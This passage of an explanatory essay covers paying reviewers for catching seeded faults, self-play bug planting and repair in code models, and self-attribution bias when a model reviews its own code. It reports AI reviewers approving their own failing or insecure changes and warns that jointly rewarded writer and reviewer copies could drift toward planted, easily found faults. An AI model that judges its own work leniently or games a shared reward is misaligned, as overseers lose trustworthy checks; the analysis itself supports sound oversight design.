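A wage can't replace rewards for an AI model, because a model that is never rewarded in training for finding faults will not learn to find more of them. Engineers therefore have to reward finding in some form, but this doesn't always lead to more false alarms. When Zhan and colleagues added the reward for precise edits, the smallest model repaired 73 per cent of the faults in new programs, up from 60 per cent with the tests alone, and its programs passed the tests about as often as before. However, the researchers knew where every bug was, and few sites have that information.

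### The reviewer who writes the tests

Suppose a site asks one of its reviewers, Dora, to write 20 seeded violations, mixes them into her own queue and pays her for each one she catches. All 20 are staged captures by the definition used for constables, but Dora has deceived nobody, because the site asked her to write them.

What the site loses is its measurement. Let *w* be the share of the seeded items that Dora wrote, and *r* the share of other people's items that she would catch. If she recognises all of her own, the site sees a recall of

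*w* + (1 − *w*) × *r*.

If Dora wrote none of them, she scores 80 per cent by being careful and zero by opening only what she wrote. If she wrote half, the scores are 90 and 50 per cent. If she wrote them all, she scores 100 per cent either way.

The obvious remedy is to send her items to other reviewers, but the site then has to decide how to pay her for writing them. If it pays for each item her colleagues miss, she will write items that are impossible to catch, and if it pays for each item they catch, she will write obvious spam such as "BUY CHEAP PILLS". Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, with a model that took turns planting bugs and repairing them. They rewarded it for bugs that only some of its repair attempts fixed, and penalised it for bugs that all or none of the attempts fixed.

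That kept the difficulty about right, but the bugs became odd. The model got better at repairing bugs written by AI and worse at repairing those written by people. The researchers then added 900 outside bugs, some of them written or edited by people. They used these in the repair exercises and also rewarded the model for planting similar ones. The model's average success rate was seven percentage points higher than with plain self-play, but only 3.4 points higher on bugs that people had written or edited.

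Planting faults can still be useful practice. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) found that a model trained both to plant and to repair bugs did better than one trained only to repair them, while a model trained only to plant them got worse. If people are at all similar, Dora might become a better reviewer by writing tests. The site could pay her a flat fee for them, give them to her colleagues, and judge her reviewing by items somebody else wrote.

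### The model that reviews its copy

If a company uses one model to write code and a copy of it to review the code, the reviewer is more likely to flag too few problems than to collude with the writer.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to judge the safety or correctness of actions, including their own changes to code. Sometimes the model rated a change in the same conversation in which it had just produced it. At other times it rated the change in a fresh conversation, where the change was presented as a user's. In the fresh conversation, the ratings scored 0.99 for separating working code from failing code, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The score fell to 0.89 when the model rated its work in the same response, mainly because it rated failing code too highly. In one test of insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve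 the change when the conversation implied that the model had written it.

Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself produce this bias, and letting it reason longer did not reliably reduce it. The bias was strongest for work the model had just produced, so a company that tests its reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code could miss the problem.

Giving the code to the copy in a fresh conversation removes most of this bias, but it doesn't give the copy any knowledge that the writer lacked. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* includes an exploratory experiment in which leading models reviewed their own incorrect programs that the tests had accepted. Even the best reviewer did far worse on these than on a weaker model's mistakes. The experiment covered only two models and could not show whether authorship was the reason. Errors that a strong model makes and a test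 misses may be harder for any reviewer to see.

Something like collusion could arise if the company trained the writer and reviewer together and both shared the reviewer's reward. Training may then favour code with faults that the reviewer easily finds, even if neither copy has agreed to anything. The company can avoid this by scoring the two roles separately. If the writer's score depends only on whether its code works, planting a fault for the reviewer lowers that score.

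Adding a reader that is not a copy would also be worthwhile, even if it is less capable. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent on 400 pairs of answers, a gain of six pairs. However, three of the leading models reached 93.3 per cent on their own.
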